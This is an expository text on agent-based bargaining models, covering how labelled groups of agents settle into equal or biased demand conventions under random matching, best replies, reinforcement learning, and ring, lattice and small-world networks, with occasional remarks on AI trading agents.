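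A rough calculation suggests why size matters. Random memories favour equality, because an agent that remembers all three demands equally often does best by demanding 50. A group leans towards demanding 30 only if more than 40 percent of the demands it remembers are 70s. Ten agents with memories of five hold 50 demands, and chance produces that large a share of 70s about one time in eight. Fifty agents with memories of 20 hold 1,000 demands, and the odds drop to a few in a million. Individual agents can still differ from their group's average and the group can drift later, so these figures do not predict how often a biased convention will form.

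Unequal conventions emerged much more often when Poza and colleagues changed the decision rule so that agents replied only to the most frequent demand they remembered. Suppose an agent remembers four demands of 30, three of 50 and three of 70. Under the original rule it demands 50, which brings 35 on average. Under the simpler rule it expects 30 and demands 70, which brings only 28 on average. A small accidental lead for one demand is thus enough to produce an extreme reply. In *Impact of tag recognition in economic decisions*, Poza, Villafáñez and Pajares likewise found no unequal conventions under the original rule and the full range of them under the simpler one. An AI agent that reduced its trading history to a note such as "green agents usually ask for 30" would be following something close to the simpler rule.

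Gérard Weisbuch (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Persistence of discrimination*, which replaced memories of other agents' demands with reinforcement learning, so that agents tend to repeat demands that have earned them a profit. Each agent keeps a score for each of the three possible demands. After each interaction, it reduces all the scores by 5 percent and adds its profit to the score of the demand it just made. It then chooses its next demand with a probability proportional to e<sup>β × score</sup>, where a higher β means a stronger preference for high scores. In the main simulations, β was 2.

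Agents that learn this way soon stop experimenting. If an agent always demands 30 percent, it earns 0.3 each time, and its score for that demand settles at 6 while the other two scores shrink towards zero. It then tries another demand only about once in 81,000 interactions. It also learns nothing when a partner demands less, because it receives 30 percent whether the partner demands 30, 50 or 70. In Axtell and colleagues' model, the same agent would remember its partners' lower demands and might eventually ask for more.

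Weisbuch simulated two labelled groups of 100 agents to see where unequal conventions come from. The neutral group always started with roughly equal scores for all three demands (30, 50 and 70), while the other group's starting scores varied from run to run. When the other group started with a strong preference for 70, it ended up demanding 70 and the neutral group ended up demanding 30. When it started with a strong preference for 30, it kept demanding 30, but the neutral group settled into a stable mixture of all three demands. The neutral agents did not all move to 70, presumably because those that had succeeded with 50 had little reason to try anything else.

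Unbiased starting states never led to the unequal convention. Weisbuch concluded that learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination but does not create it, and suggested that wars and invasions often cause the initial inequality.

Models in which agents play best replies show that this conclusion does not hold for every kind of learner. In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor gave their agents no memories at the start, so chance decided the first demands. The population of ten was divided into two equal groups, and agents could demand 40, 50 or 60. Some runs still ended in an unequal convention. When no agent had a special advantage, each group was equally likely to get the smaller share. The groups were small, however, and the unequal split, 60 to 40, was mild.

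Bilancini and colleagues seem to contradict Weisbuch even more directly. They conclude that unfair conventions emerge in fair settings, meaning that a mildly unequal split can be stochastically stable when one group samples more past dealings than the other.

Bilancini and colleagues also extended the model to many possible splits, with mutations only to neighbouring demands. One group sampled 10 past dealings, and the other sampled up to 25,600. They then removed the splits closest to equality step by step. At first the long-run convention became more unequal, because the mildest unequal splits were no longer available. Once they had removed enough splits, the convention jumped to 50/50.

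The two results are compatible because "emerge" means something different in each. Weisbuch studies where learning leads from a neutral start when the groups learn in the same way and agents judge demands by their own profits. Bilancini and colleagues study where the population spends most of its time in the very long run, which doesn't depend on where it starts. They assume both a lasting difference in how much the groups retrieve and rare mutations that continue indefinitely. Their result therefore doesn't show that two identical groups will become unequal, or that the change will happen soon.

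The simulations suggest that chance alone can produce a biased convention between identical groups when populations are small, memories are short or agents follow a crude rule. In large populations, chance variations tend to cancel out, but this depends on agents starting with independent expectations. Thousands of AI agents copied from one model may share the same initial bias towards a label, and adding more copies would not average it away.

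### Which group gets the larger share

Group size can determine which group gets the larger share, even when the members of both groups are otherwise identical. In a population of 18 blue agents and two green ones that meet at random, a green agent meets a blue partner in 18 of every 19 interactions on average, while a blue agent meets a green partner in only two. Green agents therefore learn about blue agents nine times as fast as blue agents learn about green ones.

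In *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor studied what follows from this difference, using a version of Axtell and colleagues' model with 20 agents and a memory length of ten. Agents started without memories and chose demands at random only in their first meetings. The larger group made up between 50 and 90 percent of the population, and O'Connor ran each setting 10,000 times. With possible demands of 45, 50 and 55 percent, the larger group became more likely to get 55 percent as its share of the population grew, until it was nearly certain to.

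Learning quickly can be a disadvantage because early experience is a poor guide to later play. At first, partners make all three demands about equally often, so a demand of 45 earns 45, a demand of 50 earns about 33 on average and a demand of 55 earns about 18. The smaller group learns this first and starts demanding 45. By the time the larger group has learned much about the smaller one, the larger group's best reply is to demand 55. O'Connor compares this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other driver, who can still react, has to swerve.

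The effect reverses when the unequal split is extreme. Suppose the possible demands are 20, 50 and 80. Early on, against random partners, demanding 80 earns about 27 on average and demanding 20 earns only 20, so the smaller group is more likely to move towards the high demand first. The low demand earns more than the high one against random partners whenever it is above 25 percent. This agrees with O'Connor's simulations, where the larger group had the advantage if the low demand was 30 percent or more and the smaller group had it if the low demand was 10 or 20 percent. The smaller group's advantage was weaker because extreme options made the equal split more common.

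In the 30/50/70 game, a little initial suspicion greatly increases the larger group's advantage. O'Connor modeled this suspicion by having agents demand 70 with some probability when they had no experience of the other group. As this probability increased, the share of runs in which a 90 percent majority ended up with 70 rose from 20 percent to about 85 percent. Both groups were equally suspicious, but the smaller one faced the other's high demands more often and adapted to them sooner.

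Some evidence suggests that the effect also occurs among people. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* reports an experiment in which 112 participants played a bargaining game repeatedly in 14 trials, and members of minority groups received less than members of majority groups. The difference was statistically significant, though 14 trials is a small sample for a process in which whole groups settle on one convention or another.

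Power can also bias the outcome, even if only one agent has it. LaCroix and O’Connor gave one agent in a population of ten a better outside option. The better the option, the more often that agent's whole group ended up with the larger share. High demands are less risky for an agent with a good outside option, so it makes them more often. Members of the other group associate these remembered demands with the agent's label and come to make lower demands of everyone who carries it.

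This spillover depends on agents generalising from the label. When LaCroix and O'Connor paired agents permanently from the start, only the powerful agents benefited. In another setup, 40 agents met at random for 100 rounds before the pairs were fixed. A few agents in one group had an outside option better than the low demand, and about 90 percent of them ended up making the high demand. The ordinary members of their group had no better outside option than the agents they bargained with, yet 31 percent of them also ended up making the high demand, roughly twice as many as when no agents had more power.

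## When dealing with neighbours spreads equal division

When any agent may meet any other, a few agents that start demanding 50 seldom meet each other. Because most of their partners still follow the old pattern, these agents lose deals and soon go back to it. If agents deal only with fixed neighbours, a few agents next to each other that demand 50 can do much of their trading among themselves. That can be enough for them to keep demanding 50, and sometimes for the practice to spread.

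### How a small group takes over a ring

In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) studied how long a population takes to change its convention in a coordination game, where two players do best by choosing the same action. For example, two firms that need to exchange files do best by picking the same format.

Weidenholzer sets out Ellison's argument for agents arranged in a ring. Suppose each agent deals with the four nearest agents on its left and the four nearest on its right, and everyone uses action B. Suppose also that action A is the best reply whenever at least half of an agent's neighbours use it. The population can then change as follows:

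1. Four agents in a row switch to A by mutation. Each of them has only three neighbours who use A, so they may still go back.
2. The agents just outside the group, one at each end, now have four neighbours out of eight who use A. If they revise their choice before the mutants go back, they switch to A too.
3. Once at least five agents in a row use A, each of them has at least four neighbours in the group. None of them has a reason to leave, even if everyone else still uses B.
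4. The agents at the edges keep finding that half of their neighbours use A, so the group grows until it fills the ring.

If everyone deals with everyone, and A becomes the best reply once two fifths of the others use it, the change takes 40 mutations with 101 agents and 400 with 1,001. On the ring it takes four in both cases, so the expected wait there grows in proportion to (1/ε)<sup>4</sup> as the mutation rate ε falls, whatever the number of agents.

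A longer ring takes longer to fill from a single group, but it also has more places where a group can start. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, point out that this happens in parallel across the network. Going back to B is much harder because any five adjacent agents who still use A will spread it again. Leaving A therefore takes at least one mutation for every five agents, or more than 200 in a ring of 1,001.

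Ellison concluded that history largely determines what a large, fully mixed population does, but that mutation and learning may determine the outcome when agents have few neighbours.

On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, an agent next to the straight edge of a group has only one neighbour inside it. That is less than the half needed to convert it, so the group doesn't grow by itself. But two diagonally placed mutants can convert the two agents that touch them both, and the resulting square of four persists. One further mutation beside the square gives the next agent along two neighbours who use A, and the rest of that row then converts. Weidenholzer reports a wait proportional to (1/ε)<sup>2</sup>, again regardless of population size.

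### Whether equal division meets the condition

The ring argument works only if some action is the best reply when half of one's neighbours use it, whatever the other half do. Game theorists call such an action ½-dominant. A symmetric coordination game with two actions normally has one, but a game with three or more may not.

In the demand game without labels, the hardest case for equal division is an agent with half its neighbours demanding 50 and the other half making the high demand. In the 30/50/70 game, a demand of 50 then succeeds half the time and earns 25 on average, while a demand of 30 always succeeds and earns 30, so equal division fails the test. If the possible demands are 20, 50 and 80, a demand of 20 earns only 20, while a demand of 50 earns 25. Equal division also does best in this game if the other half demand 20, since a demand of 50 then earns 50 and a demand of 80 earns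 40 on average. Equal division passes the test whenever the low demand is below 25.

The difference is easiest to see on a ring where each agent has one neighbour on each side. In the 20/50/80 game, one agent that demands 50 can convert the whole ring. Each of its neighbours has two partners, at least one of whom demands 50, so 50 is their best reply. Once they switch, the first agent has a reason to keep demanding 50. A lone agent that demands 80 in a ring of equal dividers converts no one, because its neighbours still do better with 50 than with 20.

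In the 30/50/70 game, part of the ring can settle into alternating demands of 30 and 70. No agent there has a reason to change, and each pair of neighbours divides the full amount, since an agent's position serves as a label. If one of the agents demanding 30 switches to 50 by mutation, both of its neighbours, who had been demanding 70, may also switch to 50, because 50 now earns them an average of 50 and 70 only 35. The spread stops at the next agents out, which demand 30. Each has one neighbour at 50 and one at 70, so switching to 50 would lower its average from 30 to 25.

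A single mutation can also upset equal division on this ring. If one agent among equal dividers switches to demanding 70, it can push both its neighbours down to 30, and none of the three then gains by changing its demand. Where a stretch of 50s meets the alternating pattern, one mutation can move the border by two agents in either direction. The number of mutations needed favoured equal division in Young's model, but it favours neither pattern here.

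More neighbours make the failure less severe. If four of an agent's eight neighbours demand 50 in the 30/50/70 game, the agent still does best by demanding 50 unless the other four all demand 70. If three of them demand 70 and one demands 30, demanding 50 earns about 31 on average, compared with 30 for demanding 30. Equal division may therefore spread through a mixture of high and low demands, but Ellison's argument no longer guarantees it.

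Without a ½-dominant action, one can't assume that predictions for a mixed population hold when players interact only with neighbours. Weidenholzer describes a three-action game of Young's in which one action lasts in the long run if everyone meets everyone, but a different one does if players are on a ring and each has two neighbours. In other games, several conventions can coexist on the ring indefinitely.

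So the ring result applies to the extreme splits, which equal division also displaces most easily in a mixed population. For a 70/30 split, whether equal division spreads depends on the details of the network and on how agents learn.

### Alexander and Skyrms's lattice

Alexander and Skyrms used a different learning rule on their grid of 10,000 players. In each generation, every player divides ten dimes with each of its eight neighbours and compares its total earnings with theirs. If the most successful neighbour earned more, the player copies that neighbour's demand instead of working out a best reply.

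From random starting points, equal division took over the whole grid in more than 99.5 percent of runs, in about 16 generations on average. The replicator dynamics took 46 generations on average and led to equal division from only about 62 percent of starting points. In every run on the grid where equal division failed to take over, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players demanded five dimes at the start. Results were similar with four neighbours or with more than eight.

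Payoffs at the border explain why equal division spreads. Suppose everyone to the left of a straight line demands five, and everyone to the right demands four except one player beside the line, who demands six. That player gets nothing from its three neighbours on the left, who demand five, and six from each of its five neighbours on the right, who demand four. It earns 5 × 6 = 30, the most that a player demanding six can earn at the border.

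Its three neighbours across the line each lose their deal with this player and complete the other seven, so they each earn 7 × 5 = 35. The player demanding six sees that they did better and copies them. Players at the border who demand four earn at most 8 × 4 = 32, so they also switch, and the line moves one row to the right. Players demanding five have no reason to switch, since those in the second row earn 40, more than anyone on the other side can earn.

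A more extreme high demand can spread briefly. A player at the border who demands nine and has five neighbours who demand one earns 5 × 9 = 45, and all its neighbours copy it. But players who demand nine get nothing from each other, so their earnings collapse in the next generation, and equal division soon regains the sites it lost and spreads further.

With demands of 30, 50 and 70, payoffs at the border are tied. The high demander earns 5 × 70 = 350, and its fair neighbours each earn 7 × 50 = 350. Because no neighbour did better, the high demander keeps its demand for one generation. In that generation, the three agents behind it copy its 70 and the two beside it switch to 50, which leaves it with no neighbour that demands 30. It then earns nothing and switches to 50 too. A high demander earns only from neighbours that demand 30, and these become fewer as they copy more successful agents.

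Was it the neighbours that made the difference, or the copying? Alexander and Skyrms ran a control in which each player got a new set of randomly chosen "neighbours" in every generation. They also tried a softer copying rule, under which players could copy any neighbour that did better than they did, with a probability that depended on its success. Each version ran 10,000 times:

| Neighbours | Whom players copy | Runs ending in equal division |
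|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The most successful | 9,972 |
| Fixed | Any that did better, in proportion to success | 9,973 |
| Random | The most successful | 6,833 |
| Random | Any that did better, in proportion to success | 6,964 |

With random neighbours, the share fell to between 68 and 70 percent, not far above the figure for the replicator dynamics. The copying rule hardly mattered, so fixed neighbours account for nearly all of the difference. When neighbours are fixed, players who demand five, half of the surplus, can form clusters in which they mostly deal with others who demand the same. Clustering helps these players more than any others, because half is the only demand that uses up the whole surplus when both players make it.

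Alexander and Skyrms also tested whether equal division could invade. They left out players who demanded five and let the rest evolve until only demands of four and six remained, in a pattern that flipped every generation. Then they allowed occasional mutations. As soon as a very small clump of players demanding five appeared, it grew until it covered the grid. In a fully mixed population, more than a thousand players would have had to switch to demanding five at the same time.

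The philosopher Jason McKenzie Alexander extended the model in the technical report *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* (1999), where he proved a sufficient condition for populations on a grid to converge to equal division. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* (2000), he used a spatial model to defend evolutionary accounts of fairness against critics who had built a rival model to undermine them.

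### Waiting times in other networks

Real trading networks are less regular than rings or grids. A supplier may deal with a few local firms and one customer on another continent. Most of the theory about such networks concerns coordination games with two actions, in which the population starts with the worse action.

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, found that the number of neighbours does not determine how fast play converges to equilibrium. Their agents usually choose the best reply but sometimes choose the other action, and they do so less often the more payoff they would lose. The results apply as these deviations become extremely rare.

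Roughly, they measure difficulty by imagining that the agents are converted to the better action one at a time, in the most convenient order. At each stage, they count the links between converted and unconverted agents and subtract an allowance for the better action's advantage. The barrier is the highest total along the way, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier in the most difficult part of the network. On a ring where each agent has one neighbour on each side, converting the agents in order around the ring never leaves more than two links to count. In a random network, any half of the agents has many links to the other half, and the number of links grows with the population.

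| Network | Waiting time as the population grows |
|---|---|
| Ring or grid with short links only | Stays bounded |
| Grid with extra random links, mostly short | Grows, because small, tightly linked groups hold out at the end |
| Grid with extra random links, many of them long | Grows exponentially |
| Random network, same number of neighbours for each agent | Grows exponentially |

The results on slow change assume that the better action's advantage isn't too large. They show that having only eight trading partners is not enough to make a population change quickly. If those partners trade mostly with people who don't trade with each other, no small group can keep a new action going.

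Even the bounded waits can be enormous when errors are extremely rare, since an agent surrounded by the old action almost never tries the new one. Kreindler and Young therefore kept the error rate at a realistic level and studied a fully mixed population. They found that the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents if the error rate is below a critical level, but stays bounded above it. They estimated typical waits of 20 to 50 revisions per agent, about as short as in models with neighbours, if an agent chooses the new action about 5 percent of the time when nobody else is using it.

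A second paper, *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012), extended this to every finite network in which each agent has at least one neighbour. Two agents who both use the new action get a higher payoff than two who both use the old one, and mismatched agents get nothing. If agents try the new action at least 5 percent of the time when none of their neighbours uses it, and its payoff is over 83 percent higher than the old one's, the expected time until half the population has adopted it has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the network's size or shape. Where agents have different numbers of neighbours, those with more neighbours count for more towards that half. If the new action's payoff is at least 150 percent higher, the limit is below 80 revisions per agent.

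The proof replaces the map of the network with a single number, μ. While fewer than half of the agents have adopted, each revision by one agent raises the expected share of adopters by at least μ divided by the number of agents. Reaching half therefore takes fewer than 1/μ revisions per agent, or fewer than 0.42/μ if all agents have the same number of neighbours. Kreindler and Young consider a communication technology that is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week and initially make the best reply nine times out of ten, then in any network most of them will adopt it in under seven months.

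*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) removed several of the remaining restrictions. Its limit covers one-way influence, several competing innovations, and networks that change while the innovation spreads, as a marketplace's network would. In its model, the new action has an advantage that doesn't depend on how many others use it, both actions give a higher payoff when a neighbour makes the same choice, and random shocks to payoffs make agents depart from the best reply.

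Plot the probability that an agent chooses the new action against the share of its neighbours who already use it. Then draw a straight line that never rises above this curve, meets it where all neighbours have adopted, and starts as high as possible on the left. Call its starting height *L*. If *L* is above zero, the expected number of updates per agent until a share *q* of the population has adopted is at most

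(7.2 / *L*) × (1 + ln(*p* / (*p* − *q*))),

where *p* is the share at which the line's height equals the share itself, and *q* must be smaller than *p*. For a line that rises from 0.1 to 0.95, *p* is two thirds, and the limit for reaching half of the population is about 172 updates per agent.

The condition *L* > 0 fails if the shocks are small and the new action's own advantage is small compared with the benefit of matching one's neighbours. Adoption can then get stuck at a low level, and in some kinds of network the wait grows without limit as the network gets larger.

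The demand game doesn't fit these theorems well. In a coordination game, agents do best by making the same choice as their neighbours, but in the demand game 30 and 70 are best replies to each other. A demand of 50 also has no advantage of its own, and in the fractious state the first agent to try it earns less than the others. The bounds help in judging which networks and error rates make change fast, but they don't give the time equal division takes to replace a mixture of unequal demands.

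### What changes without copying, or with labels

Players copied successful neighbours in all four versions of Alexander and Skyrms's experiment, including the control. Copying matters because a neighbour's total includes deals with players whom the copier never meets. Players at the border who demand five do well partly because they also deal with the fair players behind them.

An agent that makes best replies considers only its neighbours. Just outside a straight border in the 30/50/70 game, it has three neighbours who demand 50. Demanding 50 is its best reply only if no more than three of its other five neighbours demand 70. If four of them do, demanding 50 earns 25 on average and demanding 30 earns 30, so the border stops at that agent until some of its neighbours change their demands.

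AI agents could follow either rule. An operator that compared its agents' earnings and gave each one the instructions of its most profitable neighbour would come close to the lattice model. A purchasing agent that knows only what its own suppliers have demanded can't copy more successful agents, so the lattice result is a poor guide to what it will learn.

The agents on these rings and grids also can't see labels. Equal division spreads there because high demanders meet each other or lose the low demanders they depend on. Under a biased convention between blue and green agents, high demanders don't meet in this way. Copying also helps less, because a green agent that copies a prosperous blue neighbour's demand of 70 gets nothing from blue partners who also demand 70. On a grid of labelled agents, the border between equal and unequal division can stay in place.

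## When dealing with neighbours keeps unequal division in place

Whether a border between equal and unequal division moves depends on how many partners each agent has and how it learns from them. The simplest case is a line on which blue and green agents alternate. Everyone to the left of the border demands 50, while to the right blue agents demand 70 and green agents demand 30. Each agent bargains only with the nearest agents of the other colour, the same number on each side. Agents revise one at a time, making the best reply to those neighbours' current demands and changing their own demand only if another would do better. The calculation below uses only the payoff table and does not come from a published study.

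### Where the border stops and where it moves

In Young's model, a blue agent that demands 70 does better by switching to 50 once more than 2/7 of its green neighbours demand 50. A green agent that demands 30 does better by switching to 50 once more than 3/5 of its blue neighbours demand 50. Suppose the last agent on the equal side of the border is blue. The table shows the share of neighbours demanding 50 that the first agents beyond the border would need in order to switch, and the share they have.

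| Neighbours on each side | 50s the first blue agent needs | 50s it has | 50s the first green agent needs | 50s it has | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 1 | Stands still |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 2 | Stands still |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 3, then 4 | Moves |

With three neighbours on each side, the first blue agent beyond the border has enough green neighbours who demand 50, so it switches. The first green agent then has four blue neighbours who demand 50, so it switches too. The border has moved by one pair and the next pair faces the same situation, so equal division spreads along the whole line. The same happens with any larger neighbourhood.

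With one or two neighbours on each side, the border holds only until an agent mutates. If the first green agent beyond the border mutates and demands 50, the blue agent next to it may switch to 50 before the mutant switches back, and the border moves one pair to the right. If the last blue agent on the equal side mutates and demands 70, the border can move one pair to the left in the same way. Because one mutation is enough to move the border in either direction, the border wanders and neither division has an advantage.

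### Why mild inequality is harder to displace

Rounding matters a lot in small neighbourhoods. An agent that needs 3/5 of its partners at 50 needs both if it has only two. In large neighbourhoods rounding matters less. Blue agents then switch some way ahead of the border, because their threshold of 2/7 is well below half, while green agents lag behind it, because their threshold of 3/5 is above half. The border moves towards the unequal side when the blue agents' lead is longer than the green agents' lag, which happens when the two thresholds add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 31/35.

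If the unequal split gives the favoured side *H* and the other side *L*, the thresholds are 1 − 50/*H* and *L*/50. Their sum is below 1 exactly when *H* × *L* is less than 50 × 50. In large neighbourhoods, the division with the larger product of shares therefore spreads into the other. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the same product. The rule also holds between two unequal splits, so a 60/40 district would spread into a 70/30 one that favoured the same colour.

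No unequal split has as large a product as 50/50, but a mild one comes close, and then it takes a much larger neighbourhood to get the border moving:

| Unequal split | Product of shares | Favoured side switches above | Other side switches above | Smallest number of neighbours on each side at which the border moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 1,600 | 3/8 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 70/30 | 2,100 | 2/7 | 3/5 | 3 |
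| 60/40 | 2,400 | 1/6 | 4/5 | 8 |

For the 60/40 split, rounding still stops the border at some neighbourhood sizes above eight, and the border moves at every size only from 16 upwards. A firm that deals with three suppliers on each side could therefore escape a 70/30 custom through contact with fairer neighbours but stay stuck in a 60/40 one.

Hofbauer (1999), in *The spatially dominant equilibrium of a game*, studied such borders for games in general. He calls an equilibrium spatially dominant if it takes over the whole space once it prevails in a large enough region. For games with two equilibria and agents that make best replies, the test is again whether the two thresholds add up to less than 1, a condition known as risk dominance. Hofbauer, Hutson and Vickers (1997), in *Travelling waves for games in economics and biology*, found that a different equilibrium can win under the replicator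 dynamics.

Unequal division can persist when the two groups adapt at different speeds. Hofbauer's *Equilibrium Selection* gives formulas for the extreme cases, in which one group adapts far faster than the other. For the demand game, these formulas imply that equal division displaces a 70/30 split whichever group is faster, but that a 60/40 split would spread into a district that divides equally if the disadvantaged group adapted much faster. Small minorities may adapt faster in this way, since they learn about the other group sooner.

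The argument so far assumes that agents interact along a line or a similar network. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked when a choice between two actions can spread by best replies from a finite group to an infinite population. It spreads most easily when the pattern of interaction is sufficiently uniform and the number of agents within a given number of steps does not grow exponentially as the steps increase. A line meets both conditions, but many trading networks don't, because they consist of tight groups with few links between them.

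### Communities on a labelled lattice

In *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* (2011), Poza, Santos and colleagues placed 100 agents, 50 with each of two labels, at random on a ten-by-ten grid whose opposite edges join. In each period, every agent picked one of its eight neighbours and bargained with it. Each agent kept a separate memory of ten demands for each label and chose its own demand at random 1 percent of the time. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, for up to 30,000 periods each.

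Each run contained three games, one between the labels and one within each label. Each game could end in equality, a stable pattern of high and low demands, or the fractious state. In about 81 percent of runs, all three settled into a regime already known from random matching. These regimes included the biased convention between labels, so dealing only with neighbours did not rule it out.

Random placement explains some of the other runs. It can cut off a few agents from everyone else with their label, such as two white agents surrounded by black ones. The pair then has no other white agents to play with and may settle on a different convention from the rest. Counting each isolated group separately raised the share of explained runs to more than 89 percent.

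In the remaining runs, agents with the same label did form connected networks, but different parts of a network behaved differently. Poza and colleagues suspected that this was due to communities, sets of agents with many links to each other and few to outsiders. To find them, they used a standard algorithm that repeatedly removes the link that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between agents. Links between communities lie on many such paths, so removing them separates the communities.

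An agent on the border of a community deals mostly with fellow members and only sometimes with outsiders. To change its demand permanently, it would have to meet outsiders more often than its position allows. It may switch back and forth between two demands, but it seldom passes on the outsiders' practice, so each community keeps its own regime.

The algorithm divided 1,007 networks into 6,366 communities. About 92 percent of the agents fitted the explanation, because they either behaved like the rest of their community or were on its border. More than 60 percent of communities contained no exceptions.

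The test is lenient, though, because any behaviour by an agent on the border of a community counts as explained, and in small communities many agents are on the border. A network can have at most 50 agents with the same label, and the average one contained more than six communities, so a typical community had eight members or fewer. Poza and colleagues do not report how well a random division into communities would have done on the test.

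Their test also covers only deals within a label, whereas a biased convention governs deals between labels. For those deals, the best-reply thresholds suggest that a community dividing 70/30 can keep its convention among equal-dividing neighbours if each favoured member has at least 5/7 of its other-label partners inside the community and each disadvantaged member has at least 2/5. An equal community surrounded by 70/30 dealing needs at least 2/7 for the members whom the outside convention would favour and at least 3/5 for the others. Both communities can easily meet these thresholds in a network of tight groups, so they can exist side by side.

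### What the simpler reply rule changes

Agents in this lattice model replied to the demand that appeared most often in their memory, without weighing payoffs. Poza and colleagues had already tried this simpler rule without a lattice. In those simulations, unlabelled populations using it reached equality first less often than those using the original rule, and took longer when they did.

The rule removes the advantage that the equal split gets from its larger product. In the border calculation, blue agents now switch to 50 when most of the green demands they remember are 50s, and green agents switch when most of the blue demands they remember are 50s. Both thresholds are one half, so they add up to 1 however unequal the other split is. A border would therefore stand still or drift at random in a neighbourhood of any size, even between 50/50 and 90/10.

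The lattice results are therefore good evidence that inequality can survive among neighbours who use this rule, and weaker evidence about agents that calculate expected payoffs.

### Small-world networks

The same simple rule can still lead to equality if agents have no labels. In *Evolution of Equity Norms in Small-World Networks*, Santos, Poza and colleagues (2012) placed 100 unlabelled agents on a ring, with eight neighbours each on average, and redirected some of the links to random agents. Redirecting a few links makes a "small world", in which most of an agent's neighbours are still linked to each other but any two agents are only a few links apart. Redirecting them all gives a random network.

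On the plain ring, almost every run reached equality, and a few long links made hardly any difference. With a fifth of the links redirected, about 80 percent of runs reached equality. On random networks only about half did, and the rest ended in the fractious state. Larger populations reached equality more often, and with more than 400 agents nearly all runs did, even with a fifth of the links redirected.

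Whether unequal division persists depends largely on triangles, groups of three agents who all deal with each other. A triangle can't sustain a pattern of high and low demands, because at least two neighbours would have to make the same demand. The same is true of any loop with an odd number of agents. Clustered networks contain many triangles, so stable unequal patterns can't form there, and agents either settle on equal division or remain in conflict.

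Santos and colleagues add that triangles protect equality. If one of three equal dividers switches to demanding 70, the other two still succeed with each other and keep demanding 50. If they dealt only with the agent that switched, they would have reason to drop to 30. Whether they keep demanding 50 in the triangle depends on the reply rule. An agent with one partner at 50 and one at 70 averages 25 by demanding 50 and 30 by demanding 30, so an agent that weighed payoffs would choose 30.

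Equal division spread from small connected groups of agents who demanded 50. On the ring, these groups did not have to be large to keep growing, but they grew slowly because the agents they had to convert were closely linked to each other. On random networks, a group had to be much larger before it grew reliably, but then it took over quickly. Redirecting links therefore made equal division less likely to take over, but faster when it did.

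Santos and colleagues left labels out because dividing the network by label could have destroyed its small-world properties. Labels would also remove the protection that triangles give against unequal division. In deals between blue and green agents, every loop alternates between the two colours and so has an even number of members, and nothing in the network disrupts a pattern of demands for 70 and 30.

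### Learners that remember only their own earnings

Weisbuch (2018), in *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, found stable unequal districts even among unlabelled agents. The model places 1,089 agents on a 33-by-33 grid, again with joined edges, and each agent bargains with its four nearest neighbours or, in some runs, eight. Agents learn by the scoring rule from Weisbuch's model without a lattice, but all scores shrink by 10 percent per game instead of 5 percent.

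When agents discriminated strongly between scores, the grid divided into districts where everyone demanded 50 and districts where agents who demanded 70 alternated with agents who demanded 30, like the squares of a chessboard. Both kinds of district could coexist and stay in place. The share of the grid each kind covered depended on the starting scores. If agents began with low scores for 50, unequal districts covered most of the grid.

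As in the alternating pattern on the ring, an agent's position, rather than a label, determines whether it demands more or less. These districts are unequal, but they are not biased conventions in the strict sense because high and low demanders do not belong to recognisable groups.

The pattern lasts because of how the choice rule treats success. An agent that always makes the same demand and always succeeds ends up with a score of ten times its share. The chance that it picks a given other demand is about e<sup>−β × score</sup>, where β measures how strongly agents favour high scores. With β at 2, this gives:

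| Demand | Score after steady success | Chance of picking a given other demand |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | About 1 in 1.2 million |
| 50 | 5 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 30 | 3 | About 1 in 400 |

Low demanders have the most to gain from change, and they experiment fairly often. But all their neighbours demand 70, so each attempt at 50 or 70 earns nothing and leaves the score for that demand at zero. An attempt would succeed only if the neighbour lowered its own demand in the same game, which high demanders almost never do.

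Under best replies, favoured agents give way after relatively few refusals, but under Weisbuch's rule past success makes them more stubborn. Three refusals in a row reduce a high demander's score from 7 to 5.1, still above the score of an equal divider who has never failed. High demanders are therefore the slowest to try a different demand, although the inequality would end if they conceded.

The number of neighbours changed the pattern. With eight neighbours, a high demander on a chessboard would face four other high demanders and average 35. In alternating bars of high and low demanders, it would face two and average 52.5. Weisbuch's grids with eight neighbours formed bars. The extra neighbours create triangles, which make perfect alternation impossible but did not entirely prevent inequality.

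### How long the unequal districts last

Weisbuch typically checked for stability over 180,000 games per agent. An AI agent that bargained once a minute would play that many in about four months.

The districts were also less stable near the lowest values of β that support them. With β at 1.5, the equal districts slowly spread into the unequal ones, starting at irregularities in the chessboard, until only its most regular patches remained. In longer runs, equality prevailed at higher values of β. The limit was about 1.4 with 200,000 games per agent, 1.6 with 2 million, and 1.8 with 20 million, which would take 38 years at one game a minute. Weisbuch takes this trend as a sign that equality would win everywhere if the game went on forever.

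Very unequal splits did not survive. With β at 2, unequal districts disappeared once the low demand fell below roughly 25 percent. Low demanders then earned too little to keep making that demand, and without them high demanders had no one to exploit. Severe inequality is also the easiest to displace, according to the border calculation.

Faster forgetting favoured equality too, because it keeps agents' scores low and their choices less certain. But if β was too low or forgetting too fast, agents formed no lasting preference. Once equality had covered the grid, raising β to a level that could support unequal districts did not bring them back.

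### Labels on Weisbuch's lattice

Weisbuch also gave the agents orange and black labels, arranged alternately so that each agent had four neighbours with the other label. When the starting scores favoured neither label, some districts settled on 70 for orange agents and others on 70 for black agents. When black agents started out preferring 70 and orange agents 30, a single district in which black agents got 70 covered most of the grid and remained stable for the 2,000 time steps of the run.

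A patchwork of opposite conventions can also last among agents that make best replies. A 70/30 split and its mirror image have the same product of shares, so neither has an advantage that would move the border between them. Across the whole grid, the two labels might earn about the same on average even though almost every deal between them was unequal. An operator would have to compare earnings within districts to notice the inequality.

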